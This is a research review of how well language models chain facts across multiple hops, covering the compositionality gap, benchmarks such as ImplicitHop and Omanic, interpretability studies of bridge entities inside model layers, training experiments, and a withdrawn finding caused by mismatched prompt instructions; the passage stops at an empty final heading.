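Press and colleagues gave the problem a name in 2022. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those where it answers both hops correctly on their own:

gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the joined question right) / (questions with both hops right)

Suppose a model is asked about 100 films. For 80 of them, it can name the director and, when asked separately, give that director's birth year. If it gets only 48 of those 80 right when a single question asks for the birth year of the film's director, the gap is 40%. The other 20 films don't count because the model lacked at least one of the two facts.

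Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the same gap in newer models on 18 tasks, one of which goes from a film to its director to the director's birth year. For Llama 3 3B, a small model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On four selected tasks, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, which has about 400 times as many parameters.

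Models often stop one hop short of the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly but only 11 to 14 of the 20 two-hop questions. A typical mistake was to answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

The gap may overstate the problem, because one correct answer doesn't prove that a model reliably knows a fact. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for each fact in several wordings and kept only the questions where the model was right every time. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual check would have counted, but lowered the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable knowledge of the facts explains only a small part of the gap.

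Yu and colleagues call the number of facts in a question its depth, but the facts don't form a chain. One type of question asks the model to put events in order of date, and another asks which of several events came after a given one. No date depends on any other, so a question about four events doesn't require four hops. With four events, Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed 93% of the ordering questions but only 38% of the "which came after" questions, although each figure is based on fewer than 15 questions.

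### ImplicitHop: chains of real facts

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of hop count. It tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. All had reasoning switched off, so they had to answer without writing intermediate steps. The detailed results cover three of the largest model families: DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

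One half of the test uses Wikidata. Detkov and colleagues took random walks between well-known entities along 30 relations that have a single value, such as director, father and birth year. They kept 200 chains of each length from one to six hops and turned them into questions. The *Jaws* question is their own example of a two-hop chain. Two filters remove shortcuts:

- Entities that aren't next to each other in the chain can't have a direct link in Wikidata. This would exclude the question about Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, because Wikidata links Gregory directly to "saint", and also the one about Nieuw-Weerdinge.
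- No entity can appear in the name of an earlier one. Otherwise a model could find the city of the University of Oxford by reading the university's name.

Each chain comes in three versions. In the first, the prompt states all the facts but gives every entity an invented name, so the model cannot answer from memory. The prompt also contains 16 decoy chains with the same relations. For example, a question about the birth year of a film's director comes with 17 films, 17 directors and 17 birth years, and the model has to follow the links to find the right year. Picking one of the 17 years at random would be right about 6% of the time.

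In the second version, the prompt contains no facts. Detkov and colleagues first ask the model for each fact in a chain separately, and drop the chain for that model if it gets any of them wrong. The third version keeps the real names in both the chain's facts and the 16 decoys, so a model can use what it remembers as well as what it reads.

When the prompt supplied the facts with invented names, all three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly, but only 4% to 29% of the six-hop questions. With real names in the prompt, they scored 36% to 71% at six hops. Some of that gain may come from recognising that two famous names belong together rather than from following the chain. From memory, the models scored 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more hops, although they had given every fact correctly when asked.

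The filters miss one shortcut in the memory version. Two entities with no direct link in Wikidata can still appear together in a model's training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. ImplicitHop has no such filter, so models may join facts from memory even less often than its scores suggest.

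Invented facts avoid this problem because nobody has written about them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked them two-hop questions about those facts. When the models answered without writing any steps, they couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

### ImplicitHop: random graphs

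The other half of ImplicitHop requires no world knowledge. The prompt lists the links of a random graph in the form "AB-CD, YE-LY". The graph has 50 to 60 nodes, each linked to three others on average. The questions are about the nodes exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node, counted along the shortest path.

| Task | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one such node | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
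| Count all such nodes | 43–69% | 16% or less | 16% or less |
| List all such nodes | 71–100% | 12% or less | 12% or less |

When asked whether a particular node was exactly three hops away, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right 49% to 56% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

Even the scores for naming a node overstate the models' ability, because a random guess can be right. In random graphs of this size, about 8 nodes lie two hops from the start and 13 or 14 lie three hops away. A node picked at random would therefore be correct about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three hops, where the models did no better than chance.

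### Why two hops are easy in one prompt and hard in the other

In both halves of ImplicitHop, the prompt can contain everything the model needs to answer. The same three models scored 100% on two-hop Wikidata questions but 9% to 40% when asked to name a node two hops away in a random graph.

One difference is that the random graph task requires an exact distance. A node that the model reaches in two steps is a wrong answer if it is also a direct neighbour of the start. This makes counting and listing much harder, because the model has to find every candidate and check each one. But the exact-distance requirement can't explain much of the failure to name a single node. Following any two links without turning back would nearly always give a correct answer, because only about one in 20 such routes in these graphs ends at a direct neighbour.

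A more likely reason is that nothing in the random graph indicates which link to follow. A Wikidata question names the relation for each hop, and each relation has only one value, so there is only one path. In the random graph, the links have no names, and the starting node has about three neighbours, each with about three more. The model must choose one neighbour and look up its links without writing anything down. This fits the training experiments by Yao, Du and colleagues, where the number of possible relation combinations mattered more than the number of facts.

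The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the links in the random graph have no direction, so a node's label can come before or after the dash. Detkov and colleagues didn't vary these features one at a time. Giving the random graph named links, with no name repeated at any node, would show how much the choice of link matters.

### Testing the compounding-error formula

If a model has the same chance of getting each hop right, each added hop should multiply its score by the same factor. Kimi's scores with invented names are a clean test of this, because the facts are in the prompt and each chain has only one path.

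| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi's accuracy | 100% | 99% | 81% | 58% | 29% |
| Ratio to the previous score | | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Formula fitted to the three-hop score | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Formula fitted to the six-hop score | 66% | 54% | 44% | 36% | 29% |

No constant error rate fits Kimi's results. A rate low enough to match its three-hop accuracy would produce almost no decline by six hops, and a rate high enough to match its six-hop accuracy would mean missing nearly half of the three-hop questions. With 200 chains at each length, the drop in the ratio from 0.82 to 0.50 is too large to be due to chance. Lucky guesses among the 17 possible answers also raise the lowest scores, so the real decline is probably steeper.

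The memory scores also fall faster than they would if every join had the same success rate. At a constant 64% per join, the model that scored 64% at two hops would have scored about 26% at four hops, but no model scored above 12%.

Mistakes that cluster on difficult questions would make the ratio rise, so clustering can't be the explanation. The later hops must be harder even for a model that has made the earlier ones correctly. There are at least three possible reasons:

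- **Limited computation.** A model that can make only so many hops before it has to answer would do almost perfectly up to that point and then fail, much as Kimi does.
- **Training.** Models may have had little practice with long chains. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on questions with up to six facts, and its failure rate on eight-fact questions only fell from 81% to between 72% and 77%. When they included eight-fact questions in the training, it fell to 36%. These were wide questions, so long chains may behave differently.
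- **Longer prompts.** The 17 chains contain 51 facts at three hops and 102 at six, so each fact may be harder to find.

The third reason looks weak, because models can find single facts in far longer prompts. In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved single facts with 100% accuracy from prompts holding up to 7,000 facts. Its accuracy on multi-hop questions was only 31.6%, although Zahn and Chana were comparing it with their own storage system, which scored 78.9%. Padding ImplicitHop's shorter prompts with irrelevant facts until all were equally long would show whether the third reason is right.

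The number of decoy chains, at least, stays at 16, whereas in *CRiT-QA* (2026) each extra hop adds another chain of distracting text. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 52.8 at two hops to 47.9 at three and 36.5 at four, but the four-hop questions also had twice as many distracting chains as the two-hop ones.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, saw a similar pattern in a different model. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year, and made it answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, but its accuracy fell to somewhat over 75% at four hops.

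### Scoring each hop separately

A score for the final answer doesn't show which hop went wrong. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, wrote 967 four-hop questions and broke each into four single-hop questions with known answers. One asks which political party, in the home country of the author of *Candida*, was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The number is how many three-member committees a group of seven people can form. The steps are:

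1. Who wrote *Candida*? (Bernard Shaw)
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? (Ireland)
3. How many three-member committees can seven people form? (35)
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael)

Gu and colleagues asked models the whole question and also each step separately, with the answers to earlier steps filled in. Every question had four options to choose from. The models either answered directly or first wrote out their thinking step by step. The table also gives the product of the four step scores, which is what independent errors would predict for the whole question:

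| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, step by step | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
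| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, step by step | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

The product is within eight points of the real score in every row, so the compounding formula fits better here than it did for Kimi, though partly by coincidence. When models answered directly, they got only about 60% of the whole questions right even where they had got all four steps right. They made up the difference by correctly answering some questions where they had failed a step, which is easier with only four options.

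Every model does worst on step 4, mostly because its questions are harder. Gu and colleagues instead attribute the result to an inherent weakness in the later hops of a chain. Averaged over the models, 33.0% of direct answers to step 4 were wrong when the models had to build on their own earlier answers, and 28.3% were wrong when they were given the correct earlier answers. Errors carried over from earlier steps therefore account for less than five percentage points. In the *Candida* example, step 4 requires a subtraction and the founding dates of several parties, while step 1 requires one well-known fact.

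For systems that move through a graph, researchers can also score the route. Hernandez and colleagues measure the distance between the system's path and the intended one by counting the relations needed to be inserted, deleted or replaced to make them match. A system that follows "composer" instead of "director" from *Jaws* and then "birth year" has a distance of one, because only the first relation is wrong. A system that goes straight from Gregory the Illuminator to "saint" gives the right answer but has a distance of two, because it skipped both "child" relations. Hernandez and colleagues also score random walks and shortest paths, which shows how closely a system could match the intended path without reading the question.

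### How much the model matters with reasoning off

ImplicitHop covers only open models, and some closed models can make more hops from memory. Greenblatt wrote questions that chain unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", and required an immediate answer. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% at two hops and 34% at three. At four hops, every model was at or near chance. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

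A newer model goes further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and confirmed that neither used any reasoning tokens. Four of the 24 prompts lengthen the same question one step at a time, which benchmarks almost never do. The question is which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave a certain city's airport its name. Only the description of the city changes:

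| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four versions have the same answer, and the added facts are well known, so the extra hops are the most likely cause of the decline. However, the test used only one question, with 20 or 50 attempts at each version. Subramani estimates that, without writing anything, Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from passing its input through some of its layers more than once.

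### Switching reasoning on

Most people use frontier models with reasoning on, where the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 this way, and it answered over 95% of the questions correctly at every hop count from two to four. With reasoning off, Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, which answered 31% correctly at two hops and 7% at three.

Other comparisons also show large gains. The table gives the share of questions that models got wrong although they had answered every part correctly on its own:

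| Models | Questions | Little or no written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o4-mini (Khandelwal and Pavlick) | Two hops | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (Khandelwal and Pavlick) | Two hops | 41% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B (Yu and colleagues) | Four facts | 57% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B (Yu and colleagues) | Eight facts | 92% | 23% |
| Average of several models (Gu and colleagues) | Four hops | About 40% | About 18% |

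The first two rows compare different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The Qwen3-8B rows use the same model in both columns, but the eight-fact figure with reasoning is based on about 13 questions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's failure rate no longer rose with the number of facts. But reasoning can't replace missing knowledge. Gu and colleagues found that writing out steps added 21.9 points when a model had got all four single steps right, and nothing when it had got three of them wrong.

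When the facts are in the prompt, models with reasoning turned on can follow very long chains. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on problems about which objects are in front of or behind others. At medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect up to a chain length of 1,024. At 2,048, it scored 94% at high effort, but only 65% when the same problems were given in an equivalent form.

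GraphWalks, the closest counterpart to ImplicitHop's random graphs, asks a model to list the nodes at a given distance in a graph. According to AI Stats' *Graphwalks Bfs (<128k)*, a page that collects companies' own scores, GPT-5 scored 78.3% at high effort and GPT-5.4 scored 93%. ImplicitHop's models correctly listed the nodes two hops away at most 12% of the time. The graphs and scoring differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

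ImplicitHop's steep decline therefore doesn't apply to frontier models with reasoning on, at least for chains of two to four facts that the model knows or has in its prompt. It is a better guide to how models perform when set to answer immediately, which is often cheaper and faster. Many of the graph systems in the benchmark tables also use models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, although these can also be prompted to write out steps.

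Written reasoning doesn't always help so much. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), the prompt explains how each rotation in a series changes an object's orientation, and the model has to work out the final orientation. Qwen3-32B scored 62% after four rotations and 29% after eight with its full chain of thought. It scored 3% or less when meaningless filler replaced the reasoning. Filler can evidently help some models, though. Greenblatt raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60% by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

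*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* found that switching reasoning on for questions about patient records raised overall accuracy by only two points, and accuracy still fell from 34.2% at one hop to 19.6% at four. This looks like a stronger counterexample, but the model wrote very little reasoning, averaging 70 tokens at one hop and 136 at four. It also got about two thirds of the one-hop questions wrong, so joining facts can't have been its main problem.

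Models that work as agents do worse on longer chains too. *VAKRA* (2026) reports falling accuracy as questions require more tool calls in a row. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six frontier models search tools and a folder of invented financial documents that contained only the files needed for each question:

| Linked look-ups | Questions | Accuracy across the six models |
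|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 85–96% |
| 4 | 17 | 76–90% |
| 5 | 7 | 55–86% |

Each model tried every question three times. The hop counts come from the design of the questions, and Sánchez doesn't claim that a model needs exactly that many steps. Only seven questions require five look-ups, so one unusually hard question can lower a model's score at that level by 14 points. When Sánchez added the irrelevant documents back to the folder, accuracy stayed above 90% at two look-ups but ranged from 38% to 71% at five.

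## What happens inside a model on a two-hop question

The compositionality gap occurs when a model answers two single-hop questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. The usual explanation is that a model's layers run in a fixed order, so the first hop has to finish before the layers that handle the second. In the *Jaws* question, early layers identify the director as Spielberg, and later layers then have to retrieve his birth year. The model fails if Spielberg is identified too late, or if the later layers never learned to retrieve his birth year. Small models trained specifically to study this mostly behave this way. The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker, and some results from 2026 don't fit this explanation.

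### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually turn the question into a sentence for the model to complete, such as "The birth year of the director of *Jaws* is". Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The two most important tokens are "Jaws", where the model has read the whole description of the bridge entity, and "is", where it has to produce the answer.

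The simplest way to read an activation is the logit lens. A model's output step normally receives only the last layer's activations. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from a middle layer and shows which token would come out. If "Steven" scores highly at layer 10, the activation probably represents Spielberg.

Patchscopes, a more sensitive method, lets the model describe the activation in words:

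1. Run the *Jaws* sentence and save the activation for "Jaws" at layer 10.
2. Run another prompt that lists names with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the activation for "x" with the saved one and let the model continue writing.
4. If it writes about Steven Spielberg, the saved activation held enough information to identify him.

Both methods show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation while the model is answering. In activation patching, they could run the same sentence with *Psycho* as the film, save the activation that holds Alfred Hitchcock, and replace Spielberg's with it. If the answer changes from 1946 to 1899, Hitchcock's birth year, the answer depends on that activation. In attention knockout, they stop one token from receiving information from another at certain layers.

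### The early evidence for a layer order

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 questions of 52 types.

The first-hop test changed the description and used a logit lens to read the result. In the *Jaws* example, changing "the director of *Psycho*" to "the director of *Jaws*" should raise the score of "Steven". At the best layer, this kind of change raised the bridge entity's score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

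To test the second hop, the researchers shifted the activation in the direction that raises the score of "Steven", then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The birth year of Steven Spielberg is". They did in 64% of cases for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest. Larger models were therefore no better at using the bridge entity, although they were better at finding it.

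These percentages count any movement in the right direction, however small, so they don't give the share of questions that a model answers in two hops. Results also varied widely between question types, which the averages don't show. For questions about who leads the country with a given anthem, the nudge worked in over 80% of cases at every model size.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to find the layers where each entity first appears. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer without the seed entity or without the first relation. They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The table gives the average layer at which they could first read each entity:

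| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at the seed entity, right / wrong | Correct answer at the last token, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

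In all six models, the bridge entity appears before the answer on average. Biran and colleagues also conclude that the bridge entity generally appears later when the model fails. That is true of both Llama 3 models and Pythia 12B, but in the other three the difference is half a layer or less and its direction varies.

If the bridge entity arrives too late, more layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method called back-patching. For the *Jaws* question, they would save an activation from layer 20, run the sentence again, and insert the saved activation at layer 8. The information then passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

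This is an intervention, so it shows that many of the failures can be repaired without adding knowledge. However, a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and a question counted as repaired if just one pair worked. Some of the repairs may therefore be luck, especially where the answer is a common country or language. Making the same number of attempts with unrelated activations would show how many repairs happen by chance.

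Researchers at Anthropic found a bridge entity in a commercial model too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model had an internal step for Texas, which the researchers could see and manipulate. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that the Anthropic researchers also found shortcuts operating alongside the two-hop route.

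### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, extended the Patchscopes test to questions with up to four hops. They used MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions with known intermediate answers, and two fairly old models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. These are the Llama 3 results for questions it answered correctly:

| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
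| First bridge entity, average layer at the seed entity | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Final answer, average layer at the last token | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Questions where the final answer appeared first | 37% | 46% | 70% |

If a model had to find each entity before looking up the next, the last row should be close to zero. But the answer came first in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues report no inversion on two-hop questions, which is true only of the averages.

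The percentages cover only questions where Patchscopes found both entities. For four-hop questions, that was 116 of 275. In GPT-J, the answer appeared, on average, after the first bridge entity at every hop count.

A model may be able to guess an answer without following the chain. In "What is the capital of the country where the director of *Jaws* was born?", the word "capital" and a famous American film could bring up Washington, D.C. before the model identifies the director. Liu and colleagues propose a similar account, in which early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and later layers pick out the relevant ones.

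Patchscopes can also find an entity by accident. Using a setup from Biran and colleagues, Liu and colleagues insert each saved activation into every layer of the second prompt, with three attempts per layer, so a 32-layer model has 96 chances per activation to mention a common country or city. When they filtered out the generated texts least related to the question, the inversion in the four-hop averages remained, but under one filter the answer to three-hop questions came almost three layers after the first bridge entity. Counting how often an equally common but unrelated name appears would be a better check.

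To test whether the early activity matters, they added noise to the seed entity's name, saved the disturbed activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the seed entity did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the seed entity.

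The strongest inversion and the strongest effect therefore occur in different models. In Llama 3, an answer that can be read early may contribute little to the final output. In GPT-J, the early activity does affect the output, but adding noise can't show whether that is because it contains the answer or something else the model needs. The results show that what researchers can read from the layers doesn't follow a strict order, but a model may still rely mainly on the bridge entity.

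### Facts that have never served as a second hop

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues explain why their eight-layer model failed to join facts it knew. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts and trained the model from scratch on all the facts. They also gave it 273,600 two-hop questions built from 38,000 of the facts. The model saw the other 2,000 facts only on their own.

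They then asked new two-hop questions. The last column is for a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice:

| Facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second | over 80% | 97% |
| Only the first | about 0% | 97% |
| Neither | about 0% | 84% |

An appendix gives the looped model lower scores, 80% in the second row and 60% in the fourth, but those would still be far above zero for the hardest questions.

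In the *Jaws* example, a single fact about Spielberg starts with his name, so the lower layers can look up 1946 and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In the two-hop question, the model doesn't identify Spielberg until about layer 5, so layers 6 to 8 have to look up the year. They learn to do that only for facts that serve as a second hop in training.

Several interventions support this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between the relevant tokens in layers 6 to 8, the model could still answer most single-fact questions, but its two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero. They also trained only those layers on the 2,000 neglected facts, supplying activations instead of written names. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed, although the training included no new two-hop examples.

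The looped model runs the same layers twice, so whatever they learn about looking up a fact is available on the second pass. Looping also worked on real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary English. Two looped models got 74% and 79% of questions right when only the first fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, and 62% and 66% when neither had. Both models were small and trained from scratch, so looping may not help a large model as much. A similar benefit in a large model would fit Subramani's suspicion that GPT-6 Astra does well on multi-hop questions because it reuses some of its layers.

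### The same failure in larger models

The same problem may explain why the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* couldn't join two invented facts without writing out steps. The paper tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented chains, such as Russ being married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The training data included the single facts for every chain and the two-hop question for 450 of them, leaving 243 with only the single facts.

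All four models learned the facts, but their immediate answers on the 243 held-out chains were no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues' results predict this, because neither fact in any of these chains had been part of a two-hop question.

Training Llama 3 8B to use the facts in the right order left two-hop accuracy at chance in both versions of the experiment. In one, the model learned the marriages using only layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces using only layers 12 to 24. In the other, an extra objective trained it to represent the bridge entity at layer 10, which it learned to do on the training questions but not on new ones.

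The paper suggests that a model represents Hay differently when she is the answer to a question than when she is the name to look up. Zhang and colleagues found such a mismatch in their small model, where the similarity between the bridge entity's activation at layer 5 and the activation for its written name at layer 1 was about zero on a scale from −1 to 1. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81.

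Llama 3 8B did better when the second fact was real. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to name the language's creator. On average across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with about 65% when asked for the real fact directly. The paper calls this result surprising and does not explain it.

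Zhang and colleagues' findings may explain this. Facts about Scala have probably appeared as second hops in ordinary text, but Hay's birthplace never has. If so, a model should do much worse when the first fact is real and the second is invented.

Llama 3 8B could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document. But it may then have learned to associate Russ directly with the answer, Showing, without going through Hay.

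### How much practice joining takes

The small GPT-2 models that Yao and colleagues trained needed ten times as many questions for each extra hop. In a second, smaller invented world, the increase was less steep. The table gives the smallest training set that brought accuracy above 80%, with its share of all possible questions in brackets:

| World | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 entities, 10 relations | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (40%) | 80,000 (16%) |
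| 500 entities, 20 relations | 20,000 (50%) | 200,000 (25%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

The number of training examples needed grows with each hop, but more slowly than the number of possible questions. Yao and colleagues did not test smaller training sets for two hops, so the increase from two hops to three may be larger than the table shows. Accuracy can also rise abruptly as examples are added. In the larger world, it was 5% with 100,000 three-hop examples and 95% with 200,000.

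In the smaller world, larger GPT-2 models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed just as many examples. Starting from a GPT-2 model already trained on ordinary text didn't reduce that number either. Teaching shorter questions first reduced it, but mixing the same short questions in from the start helped only a little.

These experiments also provide the clearest evidence that models handle successive hops in successive layers when a question has more than two. In a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues replaced activations with ones from questions that differed in a single bridge entity. Changing the first bridge entity affected the answer most at layer 1, changing the second did so mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones did so at higher layers. Shallow models had trouble with long chains. In the smaller world, a three-layer model's accuracy was 96%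 on two-hop questions but only 38% on four-hop questions, while a five-layer model's was 100% and 95%. A model trained only on such questions may well process hops in a more orderly way than models trained on ordinary text, such as those Liu and colleagues tested.

Training on ordinary text may not be enough to teach models, at least those of moderate size, to answer two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens, mostly from the web. Each model was then given three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to give Bob's birth year immediately. No model reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but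 most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

The much larger models in the ImplicitHop study answered every two-hop question of a similar kind. They differ from Allen-Zhu's models in size, training data and later training stages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference enabled them to join facts. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training instead of leaving them to later stages.

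## A study of graph facts in the prompt, and the finding it withdrew

In September 2026, Canedo published 16 experiments in which six language models answered questions with Wikidata triples in the prompt. An early result suggested that the triples helped on shallow questions but did harm at three and four hops. Canedo withdrew this finding because the pattern came from a difference in instructions. The paper also describes several other false effects, most of them connected with hop count.

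### How the experiments worked

Canedo took 82 questions with one or two hops from LC-QuAD 2.0 and 43 deeper ones from QALD-10. For each question, Canedo used the correct SPARQL query to get the triples on the answer path, then added other true triples about nearby entities to make a set of 50. No search system was needed. On average, 23 of the 50 triples were on the answer path, probably because many questions have several answers and each answer needs its own triples.

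The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave 30,841 responses across all the experiments. Canedo scored each response from 0 to 1 with a version of F1 that counts the words it shares with the reference answer.

Most experiments used a strict prompt, which told the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to write an answer line followed by the supporting triples. A permissive prompt told the model to use the facts along with its own knowledge and did not specify an answer format.

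### Facts that seemed to do harm

The table gives average F1. Three of the figures in the top row follow from differences that Canedo reports.

| Facts in the prompt | Instruction | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer as well as you can | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Correct | Use only the facts | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| None | Use only the facts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
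| Correct | Use the facts and your own knowledge | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The original experiment compared the first two rows. At one and two hops, models scored higher with the facts, but they scored 0.082 lower at three hops and 0.338 lower at four. Canedo first took this as evidence that triples written out as text interfere with multi-hop reasoning.

But only the models given facts were told to use nothing else. A model that remembered an answer could give it in the first row but was not allowed to in the second. This instruction has a large effect by itself. On all 125 questions, with no facts in the prompt, average F1 was 0.299 when models could use their own knowledge and 0.035 under the strict prompt.

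Canedo thinks the mistake is easy to make. When researchers put facts in a prompt, they also tell the model to rely on them, because it may otherwise ignore them. For the comparison prompt, they remove the facts and also the instruction, which no longer seems to apply. Each prompt makes sense by itself, but the two now differ in two ways. Canedo didn't check how many published studies have this flaw.

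The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, which both use the strict prompt. Adding the facts raises F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two, 0.268 at three and 0.147 at four. The first three gains are far too large to be chance. The four-hop gain comes from 12 questions, seven of which show no gain, and it falls to 0.028 without the two questions that gained most. If facts made no difference at four hops, a gain this large would still occur about 11% of the time.

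The matched comparison shows that models can use the triples, not that they do better with a graph than without one. Models that must answer only from supplied facts, but are given none, score almost zero at every hop count, so the gain from adding facts is nearly the same as the score with facts. The original comparison is more useful for choosing between a strict graph system and the same model without a graph. On these deep questions, the model did better without the graph, but that doesn't show that triples disrupt its reasoning.

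### Why the question is still open

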